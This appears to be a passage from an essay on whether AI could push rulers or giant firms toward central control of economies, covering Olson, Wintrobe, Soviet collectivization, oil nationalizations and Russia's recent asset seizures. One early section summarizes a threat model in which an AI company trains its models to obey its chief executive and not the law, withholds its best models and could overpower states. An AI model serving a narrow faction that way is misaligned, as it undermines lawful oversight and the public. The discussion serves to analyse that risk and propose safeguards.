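Today's AI teams fall well short of this. Imas and colleagues cite experiments in which output grew with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68. Doubling the team therefore raised output by only about 40 to 60 per cent, although this measure ignores the value of finishing sooner. They also expect regulation, competition between AI providers and limits on capacity to prevent one firm from taking over in practice. If their distinction is right, AI could keep improving at individual tasks for years without enlarging firms, and then a modest improvement in teamwork could enlarge them quickly.

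### Who would control a giant firm?

Control can be more centralized than is efficient, because an owner or a ruler cares about their own share and their own safety. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig instead rank arrangements by total surplus and assume that the parties choose between them cooperatively. Suppose that dispersed ownership produces 100 and leaves the person at the centre with 40, while central ownership produces 90 and leaves that person with 60. The managers would gain 30 from dispersal, so they could pay the person at the centre the missing 20 and still be better off. But the person at the centre would agree only if the managers could be trusted to pay once they held the assets. That person may also fear that independent managers would support a rival, a risk the model leaves out.

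In a separate discussion of politics, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig write that large firms can lobby harder, and that firms whose AI answers people's questions can influence what the public believes. They also worry that workers whose knowledge no longer gives them bargaining power will have less reason to acquire skills, which could in time weaken democratic participation.

Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, describes a more direct danger. The leading AI companies have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years, but Cotra argues that such a lead could become enormous once AI speeds up AI research. A company three months ahead leads by about 19 per cent if capability doubles every year, but by a factor of about 90 if it doubles every two weeks. Police and armies might then have no defence against the company's AI except the same company's AI. If the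 company had trained it to obey the chief executive, the state would depend on AI that took orders from somebody else. The company could also keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons.

That last possibility weakens Goldfarb's hope that wide access will disperse power, since the public may have access only to weaker models. Cotra proposes two remedies. The first addresses this problem by requiring companies to sell any model they use internally. The second would require them to train models to obey the law and not the company, and to set up internal controls that stop anyone from secretly changing this. An outside body would have to check that companies comply with both. Cotra also considers keeping several companies level with one another, but worries that a closer race would leave less time to make AI safe.

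Governments have strong powers against such a company if they use them early enough. They can break it up or refuse it a licence, and Hadfield and Koh expect governments may want to license AI agents for work in fields such as law and finance. A company also needs the state's courts to enforce its contracts, and its data centres are on some state's territory. One reader, Linch, replied to Cotra that partial or full nationalization of AI companies was much more likely than a company overpowering a state, and that nationalization would also concentrate power.

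Linch's outcome seems more likely as long as soldiers and police can act without the company's help. A government can seize a firm worth more than most countries, because the firm's wealth consists largely of legal claims that the government's courts uphold. The danger Cotra describes arises only if the people who would carry out the seizure rely on AI loyal to the firm, and the firm's lead grows faster than officials can notice and respond.

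Private centralization could make it easier or harder for a ruler to take control of the economy. Taking over one company that already directs most of an economy is much easier than building a planning ministry, and the ruler would acquire the company's data and AI workforce. But the owner of such a company could resist far more effectively than thousands of shopkeepers, which would make taking control harder even if planning itself took no effort.

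## What does a ruler gain and lose by taking control of the economy?

A ruler gains from taking over only if the extra control (*V*) is worth more than the lost output (*pY*) and everything else the ruler loses (*C*) combined. This is true whether the ruler faces one giant firm or thousands of shops. Economists who study dictatorship have worked out much of what goes into *V* and *C*.

### The bandit who stays

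In the 1920s, the Chinese warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed the people of his territory heavily and kept much of the money, yet most of them apparently preferred him to the roving bandits his army suppressed. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, the economist Mancur Olson (1993) argued that roving bandits take whatever they find and leave, so people have little reason to produce anything. A "stationary bandit" like Feng, who robs the same victims every year, collects more in the long run if he takes only part of what they produce, keeps other thieves away and provides public goods, such as peace and order, that raise output.

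Olson calls the ruler's stake in the country's output an "encompassing interest". If taxes bring the ruler a third of national income, he receives a third of whatever a new road adds to it, so he builds the road only if it adds at least three dollars for each dollar it costs. He stops raising taxes when taking one more dollar would discourage enough work to reduce national income by three dollars, because the tax he lost on that income would cancel the gain. *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson, 1996) proves that a majority ruling in its own interest would take less, since its members also earn market incomes that high taxes reduce.

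A ruler who receives a third of national income bears only a third of any loss of output. Taking control of the economy can therefore make the ruler richer even if it makes the country poorer, as long as it raises the ruler's share enough. According to Olson, Stalinist regimes took a larger share of output for their own purposes than any other regimes had. Econlib's *Biography of Mancur Olson is Now Online* summarizes his later account of how they did it. The state owned the land and nearly all the capital, so it collected most of the income from them. It also kept basic wages low but let workers keep most of what they earned from extra work.

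Suppose a worker produces 100, of which 20 comes from extra effort. A flat tax that collects 50 takes half of everything, including half of the extra 20. A state that sets wages can instead take all 50 from the first 80 and leave the worker the whole 20. It collects the same amount, but the worker now earns twice as much for the extra effort, so the state can take more before people stop trying.

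Olson wrote that this method made the system uniquely dependent on its managers, which eventually proved fatal. Murrell and Olson (1991), in *The Devolution of Centrally Planned Economies*, argue that a dictator's stake in output can explain why planned economies grew quickly at first. Over time, however, groups of subordinates learned to collude, especially by restricting the information that reached the centre. If Dai's loyal AI workers replaced those subordinates, the ruler would keep income that officials used to divert. AI could therefore make control more attractive even if total output stayed the same.

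A stationary bandit respects property only while he expects to stay in power long enough to gain more from taxing it than from seizing it. If a factory is worth 100 and pays 6 a year in tax, a ruler who expects to last twenty years collects 120 by leaving it alone, but one who expects to last five would collect only 30 and does better to seize it. Neither can reassure the owner by promising not to seize the factory, because no judge can overrule an autocrat. Owners know this and invest less. A dictator's market economy is therefore likely to produce less than a democracy's, so comparing East Germany with democratic West Germany probably overstates what a dictator would lose by switching to a command economy.

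The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), objects that Olson's theory makes the ruler too much like a profit-maximizing businessman, which describes Stalin and Mao poorly. Olson did allow for other motives, and thought dictators harmed their subjects most by wanting armies, prestige and territory, and much less by wanting palaces. But his ruler still needs output to pay for these things, whereas a ruler who enjoys being obeyed may accept a smaller income in exchange for more obedience.

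### Paying for loyalty and fear

In *The Tinpot and the Totalitarian*, the economist Ronald Wintrobe (1990) allows for such a ruler. His "tinpot" dictator wants to spend as little as possible on staying in office and the rest on palaces and Swiss bank accounts, while his "totalitarian" dictator wants as much power over the population as possible. Both have to divide their resources between repressing opponents and rewarding supporters.

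Repression alone doesn't make a dictator secure, because frightened people pretend to be loyal and he can't tell how much support he really has. Wintrobe (2001) calls this insecurity the Dictator's Dilemma. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026) have since modelled it formally in *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?*, and they point out that heavy repression also leaves the opposition unsure how popular the dictator is.

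Dictators therefore also buy support, much as firms do. A firm that pays more than its workers could earn elsewhere gives them something to lose. Wintrobe argues in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* that this works better for a dictator than for a firm, because people have fewer opportunities outside the system that the government controls (quoted in Caplan's 1999 review).

Suppose an official earns 100 and could earn 80 in a private firm. Dismissal then costs the official 20. The ruler has to raise the salary to 130 to increase that loss to 50. If the ruler also controls the private firms, and a dismissed official can find only work that pays 30, a salary of 80 is enough to create the same loss, so the ruler has the same hold over the official for 50 less.

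Taking control of the economy can also break up groups that might act without the ruler. The book, as Caplan describes it, distinguishes vertical loyalty, which ties subordinates to the dictator, from horizontal loyalty, which lets people make and keep agreements with one another, possibly against the dictator. It interprets Stalin's terror as a way to replace Old Bolsheviks who were loyal to the party or to each other with an elite that owed everything to him. Business owners who lend to each other and honour each other's contracts also have horizontal ties, which a ruler weakens by taking their firms.

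Caplan thinks the theory neglects a problem that Olson made famous. If opponents enjoy a benefit as much as supporters do, nobody has a selfish reason to support the person who provides it. He applies the point to a politician who brings a dam or a bridge to a district, but it applies equally to a dictator who brings prosperity. A ruler can withhold jobs and flats from individuals, however, which gives him some reason to prefer a poorer economy that offers more of these rewards. Prosperity is still worth something to him, since Caplan accepts that politicians who deliver dams and bridges do become popular. He thinks people support them to express their views, without expecting anything in return.

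According to Wintrobe, a weakening economy leads a tinpot dictator to repress more and a totalitarian to repress less. If the same logic holds in reverse, AI that made a planned economy richer would lead a tinpot to relax control and a totalitarian to tighten it. The historical support for this is thin. Wintrobe cites the Soviet Union, arguing that repression eased there as the economy got worse, but Caplan replies that this confuses the level of prosperity with its rate of growth. Soviet growth slowed in the later decades, but people were still richer than they had been under Stalin.

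### Why a ruler may refuse growth

A growing private economy can threaten a ruler. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) argue that some nineteenth-century rulers opposed railways and factories they could have taxed because they feared losing power. They call this the "political replacement effect". New technology makes the country richer, but it can also enrich a rival class or gather discontented workers in cities. Nobody can credibly promise to compensate rulers once they have lost power, so rulers may block a change that would benefit the country as a whole.

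In the model, a ruler decides whether to allow a change that multiplies output by α. Citizens then learn how costly it would be to replace him, and do so if a successor would leave them better off. The ruler's advantage over challengers is µ if he allows the change and γµ if he blocks it, where γ is at least 1 because a familiar economy is easier to control. His chance of surviving is ½ + µ if he allows the change, and ½ + γµ − (α − 1) if he blocks it (no chance can go below zero or above one). The subtraction reflects the fact that citizens who have missed the gains have more reason to replace him. He blocks the change when

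½ + γµ − (α − 1) > α(½ + µ).

For a change that raises output by 10 per cent, with γ = 2, rulers of different strength choose as follows.

| Ruler's advantage, µ | Chance of surviving if he allows the change | Chance of surviving if he blocks it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 55% | 50% | Allows |
| 0.2 | 70% | 80% | Blocks |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | Allows |

Rulers give up growth when they are fairly secure but could still lose power. Weak rulers have to deliver growth to survive, and rulers whom no one can threaten can enjoy it safely.

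Acemoglu and Robinson see this pattern in nineteenth-century Europe. Russia built only one railway line under Nicholas I, who reigned from 1825 to 1855. Emperor Francis of Austria refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". Both regimes also had much to lose, because near-feudal control over peasants earned landowners far more than they would have made under open competition. British landowners, and Prussian ones after about 1850, were secure enough not to block industry. Russia changed course after losing the Crimean War, and Japan did so after American warships arrived in 1853, because being backward had made them easy to attack. Industrialization then brought Russia the unrest its rulers had feared, culminating in the revolution of 1905.

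Acemoglu and Robinson call these interpretations speculative. They have no measure of how secure each elite was, which makes it easy to fit the theory to each country after the fact. But the quotations do show that some rulers knowingly gave up growth to protect their position.

A ruler who takes over a market economy similarly accepts lower output in return for safety. If the model is right, rulers who are partly secure should be the most tempted to do this. A foreign threat pushes a ruler towards whichever system produces more. That has favoured markets so far, but it would favour central planning if AI made planning more productive, as Dai argued. But AI planning would also be a new technology, and it could weaken the ruler by giving power to whoever runs the computers.

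### When would lost output decide the matter?

A simple model combines these ideas. Its numbers are invented for illustration and it comes from none of the works above, although Acemoglu and Robinson use a formula of the same form to value a ruler's position. Each year a ruler takes a share *s* of output *Y*, and stays in power for another year with probability *q*. The expected total take is *sY* + *qsY* + *q*²*sY* and so on, which adds up to

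*sY*/(1 − *q*).

In a market economy with *Y* = 100, *s* = 20% and *q* = 0.95, the ruler takes 20 a year for an average of 20 years, or 400 in total. Suppose control raises *s* to 30% and cuts output by the efficiency penalty *p*. Control will also change *q*, but theory alone doesn't show whether *q* rises or falls. Dependent officials make the ruler safer, but dispossessed owners and nervous officers are a threat.

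| *q* under control | Average years in power | Expected take with no penalty | Control pays if the penalty is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 25 | 750 | 47% |
| 0.93 | 14 | 429 | 7% |
| 0.90 | 10 | 300 | Never pays |

If control makes the ruler slightly safer, raising *q* to 0.96, the ruler gains from it as long as the output penalty is below about 47 per cent. Sleifer estimates that East German output per head was 44 per cent below the West German level, and even a loss that large would not deter this ruler, so AI is rarely needed. If *q* falls to 0.93, the ruler gains only when the penalty is below about 7 per cent. The German record suggests a much larger loss, so the ruler would choose the market without AI but would choose control if AI removed the penalty. If *q* falls to 0.90, the ruler expects 300 from planning even if it loses no output, against 400 from the market. The planned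 economy would have to produce over a third more than the market economy before the ruler gained anything.

Small changes in *q* matter so much because they change the expected length of the ruler's whole career. Let *r* = 1 − *q* be the yearly risk of losing power under control. With the shares above, control pays when

*p* < 1 − (2/3) × (*r*/0.05).

Each extra percentage point of yearly risk lowers the largest penalty a ruler would accept by about 13 points. With a 30 per cent penalty, a ruler gains from taking control if the yearly risk is below 5.25 per cent. With no penalty, that threshold rises to 7.5 per cent. AI that removed a 30 per cent penalty would therefore change the decision only for rulers whose yearly risk after taking control was between those two figures. Rulers at lower risk would already have taken control, and those at higher risk would still refuse.

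That range is wider for impatient rulers. If a ruler values income 5 per cent less for each year of delay, the break-even penalties for the three values of *q* become about 40, 20 and 1 per cent. An impatient ruler cares less about losing power in the distant future and so will accept more risk for a larger share today. Removing a 30 per cent penalty then changes the decision at any yearly risk between about 5.5 and 10 per cent.

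The model leaves out several factors. Ousted dictators often lose their freedom or their lives as well as their income, so *q* matters more than the formula implies. Lost output can also lower *q* by provoking revolts or leading to defeat in war. And AI might raise *q* directly, for example through better surveillance, without making planning more productive.

### Is lost output what holds rulers back?

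The main objection to the idea that AI will lead rulers to take over the economy is that the lack of workable planning isn't what holds them back. One version is that rulers who want control already take it. They resemble the ruler whose *q* rises to 0.96, who gains despite a very large loss of output. The best evidence for this would be rulers who had good reason to expect output to fall, took control anyway, and kept it after output fell. Such cases can't settle the question alone, because they exclude rulers who were deterred by the expected losses. We would also need to know why other rulers held back, and whether any who took control later gave it up to revive the economy, which would mean that lost output did constrain them.

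Another version is that allies or incentives, rather than a lack of computing power, stop rulers from taking control of the economy. Officers, officials and business owners may threaten to remove a ruler who attacks their property, as in the case where *q* falls to 0.90. Evidence for this would include rulers whose allies overthrew them or forced them to back down, and rulers who moved against owners only after weakening the allies who might have defended those owners. A better planning computer would not have helped these rulers, though AI soldiers might have.

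Incentives affect *p* instead, because faster computers would not stop managers from deceiving planners. Evidence for this view would include planned economies that gained little from better computers, and economies that raised output by letting people keep more of what they produced, even though planners knew no more than before. But this evidence would mainly cast doubt on AI that does the planners' arithmetic, and much less on AI that replaces the managers.

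A ruler may also be able to control the economy without planning it. Suppose that threatening private owners with prosecution and loss of credit raises *s* to 25%, reduces output by 5% and leaves *q* at 0.95. The ruler's expected take is then 475, compared with 400 from an undisturbed market. Full planning with the same *q*, a 30% share and a 30% output penalty would bring only 420, so the ruler would do better with threats alone. If AI removed the penalty, however, planning would bring 600 and the ruler would have a reason to adopt it. The objection that rulers don't need planning is therefore convincing only if those who leave firms in private hands get about as much income, obedience and security as those who plan. If planners get noticeably more, more efficient planning could still tempt a ruler who already controls private owners.

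## Have rulers taken control knowing it would cost output?

Between 1929 and 1933 the Soviet government pushed most of the country's 25 million peasant households into collective farms, which had to deliver grain to the state at prices the state set. The harvest shrank, the herds roughly halved and millions of people starved, yet Stalin kept the collective farms and so did the Soviet leaders after him. This looks like the best case for the objection that rulers who want control take it whatever happens to output. How far it supports the objection depends on what losses Stalin and his colleagues expected when they started.

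### From the grain crisis to the famine

Under the New Economic Policy, the partial return to markets that Lenin allowed in 1921, peasants farmed their own land and chose how much to sell. In 1926 and 1927 the state cut the price it paid for grain, and the shops had few goods for peasants to buy, so many stored their grain or fed it to their animals. By January 1928 state agencies had bought about 4.9 million tonnes from the new harvest, down from 7 million a year earlier, and the cities were running short of bread. The economic historian Paul Gregory, drawing on the Soviet archives in *The Political Economy of Stalinism* (2004), puts much of the blame on the state's pricing.

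Nikolai Bukharin, the party's leading theorist, drew the same lesson at the time. He wanted to pay peasants more for grain, make more of the goods they wanted, import food if necessary, and let industry grow only as fast as the countryside could support. Stalin went to Siberia in January 1928 and had officials confiscate grain that peasants were holding back and charge those peasants with speculation. That eased the immediate shortage but gave peasants a reason to sow less. The party rejected Bukharin's proposals and, in November 1929, removed him from the Politburo, its ruling committee.

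Under the five-year plan adopted that spring, collective farms were to cover about a fifth of the land by 1933. By winter the leadership wanted the main grain regions fully collectivized within a year or two. Party workers from the cities pressed whole villages to sign up, and the police deported about 1.8 million people in 1930 and 1931 as "kulaks", a word for rich peasants that officials also used for anyone who resisted. On paper, the share of households in collective farms rose from under a tenth in autumn 1929 to more than half in March 1930.

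Peasants slaughtered animals to avoid handing them over to collective farms, and the police recorded more than 13,000 disturbances in 1930. With the spring sowing at risk, Stalin retreated. In "Dizzy with Success", an article *Pravda* printed on 2 March 1930, he blamed local officials for forcing people to join. More than half of the member households left within months. The weather and the harvest were both good that year. The campaign resumed in the autumn, this time with crushing taxes on those who stayed outside, and by 1932 about 60 per cent of households were in collective farms.

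Alec Nove's *An Economic History of the U.S.S.R.* (1969) gives the figures below. Later historians think the harvests of 1931 and 1932 were even smaller.

| | 1928 | 1930 | 1931 | 1932 | 1933 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grain harvest (million tonnes) | 73.3 | 83.5 | 69.5 | 69.6 | 68.4 |
| Grain taken by the state (million tonnes) | 10.8 | 22.1 | 22.8 | 18.5 | 22.6 |
| State's share of the harvest | 15% | 26% | 33% | 27% | 33% |
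| Cattle (millions) | 70.5 | 52.3 | 47.9 | 40.7 | 38.4 |
| Pigs (millions) | 26.0 | 13.6 | 14.4 | 11.6 | 12.1 |
| Sheep and goats (millions) | 146.7 | 108.8 | 77.7 | 52.1 | 50.2 |

Most estimates of deaths in the famine of 1932 and 1933 range from 5.5 to 8.5 million for the whole Soviet Union. Most estimates for Ukraine are between 2.6 and 3.9 million, and well over a million people died in Kazakhstan, where officials also forced herders to settle.

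Bad weather was not the main cause of the famine, at least in Ukraine. Broadstreet's *Stalin's Famine* describes work by the economist Natalya Naumenko, who found that weather does not predict the fall in the Ukrainian harvest. Among districts with similar soil, past productivity and 1932 weather, she found that more people died in 1933 where there were more collective farms. One likely reason is that officials could take grain more easily from a collective farm than from hundreds of separate barns. Markevich, Naumenko and Qian (2024) calculate in *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33* that Ukraine grew enough food in 1932 to avoid famine.

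### What the leaders knew

Soviet leaders had good reason to expect that seizing grain would reduce the harvest. When they did so during the civil war, peasants responded by sowing less, and a famine followed in 1921. Bukharin had also warned them. In July 1928 he told Lev Kamenev, another leading Bolshevik, that Stalin's course would end in uprisings that Stalin would have to drown in blood.

But they also expected to gain. Stalin predicted in November 1929 that within about three years the country would be one of the world's great grain producers, because large farms with tractors would outproduce millions of small ones. This was propaganda, but the party had long believed in large-scale farming, and there is no sign that Stalin privately expected output to stay down for years. He foresaw violence and disruption but badly underestimated how much output would fall.

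Stalin knew about the famine by June 1932, when he wrote to his deputy Lazar Kaganovich that fertile districts of Ukraine were in a state of famine. The government made some concessions, lowering the grain targets several times and letting collective farmers sell their surplus in markets. But it also exported 1.7 million tonnes of grain that year, made theft from the collective farms punishable by death, and in January 1933 ordered the police to prevent starving peasants from leaving Ukraine. Markevich and colleagues confirm that these restrictions on movement raised the number of deaths.

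Collectivization is therefore strong evidence that a ruler may keep control after seeing the harm it does, but much weaker evidence that a ruler will take control while expecting a large permanent loss of output. If anything, it supports the view that workable planning would matter, because Soviet leaders took over farming when they wrongly believed that central direction would produce more.

### Grain, doctrine or obedience?

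Stalin's motives also matter, because a ruler who wants grain weighs the losses differently from one who wants submission. Stalin told the party's Central Committee in July 1928 that peasants had to pay something like a "tribute" to build up industry. The table supports the view that he wanted grain. Between 1928 and 1933 the harvest fell by 7 per cent, but the state's take more than doubled. This closely matches Olson's theory, in which a ruler gains from a smaller economy by taking a larger share of it.

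Industry grew. Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues (2012), in *Was Stalin necessary for Russia's economic development?*, report that from 1928 to 1940 output per head rose by 80 per cent, the output of machine tools grew twentyfold, and agriculture's share of the workforce fell from 74 to 54 per cent. So total output rose, while farming and living standards suffered. To work out whether the population gained in the end, Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues (2013), in a paper of the same title, measured how far the economy departed from an efficient one, for example because barriers kept workers on farms, and compared Stalin's record with a projection from tsarist times. They found that his policies left consumers worse off by the equivalent of 24 per cent of their consumption between 1928 and 1940, and better off by 16 per cent after 1941. Someone born in 1928 was about 1 per cent worse off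 over a lifetime, before counting political repression. The later gain depends on crediting post-war growth to what Stalin did in the 1930s, which is generous.

It is less clear whether collectivization paid for the factories. In 1975 the economist Michael Ellman, using Soviet accounts, found that the countryside's net contribution to industry did not increase during the first five-year plan. The state took more grain, but it also had to send tractors to replace the horses that had died. Urban workers bore much of the burden through lower real wages. Stalin may not have foreseen this, so the finding is stronger evidence that the policy worked badly than that he had a motive other than extraction.

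However, extraction can't explain who died. Markevich and colleagues find no link between deaths and how much food each region produced, though there should have been one if officials had simply taken grain wherever there was most of it. Mortality in 1933 rose with the share of ethnic Ukrainians in a region's population before the famine, even outside Ukraine. Moscow also planned higher grain quotas where that share was higher, so the bias against Ukrainians did not come only from local officials. *The Causes of High Famine Mortality in Ukraine, 1932-33*, a summary of the research by Qian (2024), attributes 77 per cent of famine deaths in Russia, Ukraine and Belarus to this bias, and 92 per cent of those in Ukraine. It also reports that more people died where peasants had resisted more, above all in regions with many Ukrainians.

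This supports the view that Stalin wanted to break a peasantry that could defy him, and that he feared Ukrainian peasants most. The historians R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft disagree with the stronger claim that he set out to kill. They think he caused the famine through brutal and mistaken policies, then tried to limit it but did too little, too late. Ideology is hard to separate from either motive, because Marxist doctrine treated the small farmer as a future capitalist. But doctrine had allowed family farms for most of the 1920s, when Stalin defended the New Economic Policy against its critics on the left. The new factor in 1928 was that peasants used their freedom to refuse the state's price for grain.

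A ruler who wanted control over the harvest would not have waited for better planning, because collective farms gave the state that control with scales, guards, quotas and simple arithmetic.

### When governments seize oil companies

Learning how rulers usually choose takes more cases than one dictator in one decade, and oil provides them. Many governments have had a foreign company's oilfields on their territory and seized them in some years but not in others. Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011), in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, studied these seizures around the world from 1960 to 2006.

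*Determinants of Expropriation in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2008) begins with a model in which nationalization is wasteful. If the state runs an oil field worse than the company does, both sides should prefer a deal in which the company stays and pays more tax. In the model, the deal breaks down because the government can't commit itself not to seize the field, and the company can't commit itself to go on paying high taxes.

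An invented example shows why the oil price matters. Suppose that at a high price, a company earns 100 a year from a field and pays 50 in tax. The state would earn only 70 from the field but keep all of it, so a seizure brings the government an extra 20. At a fifth of that price, the company earns 20 and pays 10 in tax, and the state would earn 14, so a seizure brings only an extra 4. If lawsuits and lost foreign investment would cost the government 8 a year at either price, it seizes the field only when the price is high. It then gives up 30 a year of output to gain 12 for itself.

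The record fits, since governments were more likely to nationalize when the oil price was above its long-term trend and when political institutions were weak. In a summary for VoxEU, the three economists say this holds whether they measure institutions by limits on the executive or by the level of democracy. It also holds when they compare each country only with itself at other times, so the result doesn't simply reflect some countries always being both undemocratic and hostile to foreign companies.

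The statistics show when governments seized oil, but the waste is an assumption of the model. Some governments may have thought they could run the fields just as well, or cared more about national pride. Oil is also unusually easy to seize, because the wells can't move, hired engineers can keep them running, and a foreign owner has few political allies in the country. A ruler who would seize an oil company might not dare to seize thousands of domestic firms.

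Still, weak institutions made seizure more likely, which suggests that opposition at home restrains rulers who would otherwise take over. The same government was also less likely to seize when the price was low and it had less to gain, so costs do deter some seizures. If AI let the state run the field in the example as well as the company does, the gain from seizing it at the low price would rise from 4 to 10, and the government would also take it in years when the price is low.

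### Does it keep leaders in power?

A ruler who gives up output for control presumably expects to last longer. The political scientist Paasha Mahdavi tested this for oil in *Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?* (2014), which covers 65 producing countries from 1945 to 2005 and dates nationalization by the founding of a national oil company. He confirmed the role of prices and institutions, and also found that governments copied one another and were more likely to nationalize when they thought the company's share of the revenue was unfair. Companies could lower the risk by offering to renegotiate.

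Mahdavi's later book, *Power Grab* (2020), finds that nationalization increased the state's take from oil and made both leaders and their regimes more likely to survive. In the earlier model's terms, nationalization raised both *s* and *q*, which would make a substantial loss of output worthwhile for a ruler.

High oil prices may explain some of the extra survival, because they encourage nationalization and also give a government money to keep itself in office. But *Power Grab* argues that leaders nationalize when they feel insecure, which would bias the finding in the opposite direction, since insecure leaders would be expected to fall sooner than others. If they still last longer, control of the oil may be helping them considerably.

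Mahdavi compares Saudi Arabia and Iran, where governments learned in the 1940s how other oil-producing countries shared revenue with the oil companies. The strong Saudi regime left its oil in private hands in 1949, while the weak Iranian regime nationalized in 1951. That difference would make sense if insecure rulers care mostly about the next few years, like the bandit in Olson's account who doesn't expect to stay. But nationalization can also go badly for the government, as it did in Iran. A British-led boycott cut the country's oil exports to almost nothing, and in 1953 a coup backed by Britain and the United States removed Mohammad Mossadegh, the prime minister who had carried out the nationalization.

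### Russia since 2022

Mulder (2026) notes in *The New Wave of Nationalization* that governments have sometimes used nationalization to pass a business from one private owner to another. Russia has been doing this on a large scale since it invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

Russia seized 3.1 trillion roubles of private assets in 2025 and another 980 billion from January to August 2026, according to figures from the Moscow law firm NSP reported in The Moscow Times' *Власти изъяли у собственников и национализировали компании еще на триллион рублей* (2026). The 2026 figure is about half the total for the same months of 2025. A partner at the firm says it fell because the state has already taken many of the largest companies. But prosecutors have not slowed down. Courts heard 54 anti-corruption claims in those eight months, compared with 45 in all of 2025 and 13 in 2024. The total seized since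 2022 is above 7 trillion roubles, or about $84 billion, according to NV's *No one is safe* (2026).

Totals differ because there is no central register and some hearings are secret. The research centre Cedar counts only property that prosecutors have sued for. By the end of 2025 its total was 4.99 trillion roubles in more than 170 lawsuits, according to its partner institute IOS (2026).

The procedure is quick. Prosecutors allege corruption, foreign citizenship or an illegal privatization in the 1990s, and the courts nearly always agree. The courts took eight days to confiscate the gold miner Yuzhuralzoloto from Konstantin Strukov (Wiśniewska, *Putin's elite divides the spoils in Russia*, 2025). Strukov belonged to the ruling party and had a medal from Putin. In May 2026 a court ordered the seizure of the 49 per cent stake that Vadim Moshkovich's family held in the farming company Rusagro,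 and an affiliate of a state bank was running the assets within days (The Straits Times, *Wealthy Russians see empires crumble as Putin seizes assets*, 2026). By the end of 2025 only five defendants had fought off a seizure, according to bne IntelliNews' *Nationalisation hits 10% of Russian billionaires* (2026).

The state keeps some of these companies and puts others back on sale. Official figures don't show how many seized firms it has sold to private buyers, because they count them together with other federal holdings. *The state of public sector and privatization* (Malginov and Radygin, 2026) reports that the federal government sold stakes in 78 companies in 2025 for 81.7 billion roubles, 37 per cent less than in 2024. At least 57.5 billion of this came from confiscated shares and similar property. Trade in seized assets made up 40 per cent of the value of all Russian mergers and acquisitions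 in 2026, according to Charter 97's *Кремль начал «раскулачивать» лояльных бизнесменов* ("The Kremlin has begun to 'dekulakize' loyal businessmen", 2026), which summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* report.

Cedar found that over 90 per cent of the assets put back on sale went to state corporations or to Putin's inner circle, particularly the Rotenberg and Kovalchuk families. Similar groups control most of the companies still waiting for a buyer. Businesses associated with Arkady Rotenberg, a childhood friend of Putin, controlled at least 11 of the 50 largest, and people linked to Dmitry Patrushev, the son of a former security chief, headed ten more, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Members of Putin’s inner circle routinely handed control* (2026).

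Favoured buyers often pay little. Wiśniewska gives the example of the car dealer Rolf, which sold for about 35 billion roubles, a third of its valuation three years earlier. When the state wants a full price, it may find no buyer. It put Strukov's gold miner up for auction at 140.4 billion roubles, but two attempts to sell it had failed by late May 2026. The Moscow Times reported that lawyers expected that a third auction could set the minimum at a tenth of the original price.

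The government says little about its aims, but the sums raised suggest that revenue is not the main one. Privatization brought in about 130 billion roubles in 2024, less than half of one per cent of the 36.6 trillion in federal revenues. The threat of seizure may bring in more than the sales. NV reports that by October 2026 alarmed businesspeople had offered the budget hundreds of billions of roubles in "voluntary" contributions. The economist Yakovlev (2025) argues in *Why the Current Wave of Nationalization in Russia* that the Kremlin is creating an elite whose members would be ruined if the regime fell. Giving seized companies to such an elite secures what Wintrobe calls vertical loyalty.

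Wiśniewska thinks the seizures have already harmed the economy and will harm it more, because state ownership is less efficient than private ownership and the seized firms are now run mainly to meet their managers' financial needs. Putin's government had recent evidence of this risk, since private firms had done much to get the economy through the first months of sanctions. But nobody has measured the loss, and it is probably far smaller than the loss from a command economy. By June 2025 the seized property was worth about 2 per cent of a year's GDP. The federal government held stakes in 692 companies in May 2025, down from 1,130 in January 2019, although the number rose sharply in 2024. Putin has accepted some lost output to gain control over owners, but most firms still trade in markets.

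### Rulers who held back

Nobody can say how often rulers have put control ahead of output. Stalin did so in 1932, when he kept taking grain even though he knew about the famine. Many oil-producing governments probably did too, if state companies were as wasteful as the model assumes, and Putin has done so on a limited scale. Rulers who considered a takeover but dropped it because the economy would suffer leave little evidence for historians to find, so counting takeovers makes lost output look like a weaker restraint than it is.

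The oil study partly avoids this problem because it includes the years in which governments left the companies alone, when oil was more often cheap. Stalin also retreated in March 1930, at least for a season, when the sowing and public order were both in danger. The Soviet government had tolerated family farms for most of the previous decade, largely because requisitioning had ruined the harvest.

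The cases also differ in how much output was at stake. Rulers have knowingly accepted losses in a single industry or from a limited number of seized firms. Whole command economies are much rarer, and the leaders who built the best-documented one expected planning to produce more than capitalism. So there is little direct evidence on whether a ruler would impose central planning if they expected it to cut national output by a third. The record supports the objection well for seizures of particular companies, but it can't rule out that the expected loss of output has kept some rulers from planning the whole economy.

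## Can a ruler control an economy without planning it?

In the 1930s Nazi Germany turned its economy towards war but left most firms in private hands, and no central office set output for the whole economy. If the regime still got what it wanted from industry, a ruler who fears the inefficiency of central planning can take control without it. AI that made planning work would then matter less to that ruler's decision about whether to take control.

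### How the controls built up

The controls began with foreign currency. Germany had introduced exchange controls in the summer of 1931, before Hitler took power. His government kept them and refused to devalue the mark, so foreign currency stayed scarce. Temin (1991) explains in *Soviet and Nazi Economic Planning in the 1930s* that firms could then import materials only with the help of the state bureaucracy. Officials later rationed materials produced at home too. The historian Peter Hayes writes in *Corporate Freedom of Action in Nazi Germany* that by 1938 the state was rationing every factor of production.

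The Nazi regime destroyed the trade unions in May 1933 and gave officials the power to set wages. Real wages were almost the same in 1937 as in 1928. In the autumn of 1936, a new price commissioner banned raising prices above their 17 October level. Fixed prices made rationing hard to give up, because when steel ran short, an official had to choose which buyers got it.

Investment worked in much the same way. The state held interest rates at 4.5 per cent and capped dividends at 6 per cent, and at those rates firms wanted more credit than they could get. Private issues fell from over half of all new securities in 1933 and 1934 to about a tenth from 1935 to 1938, and government bonds made up most of the rest.

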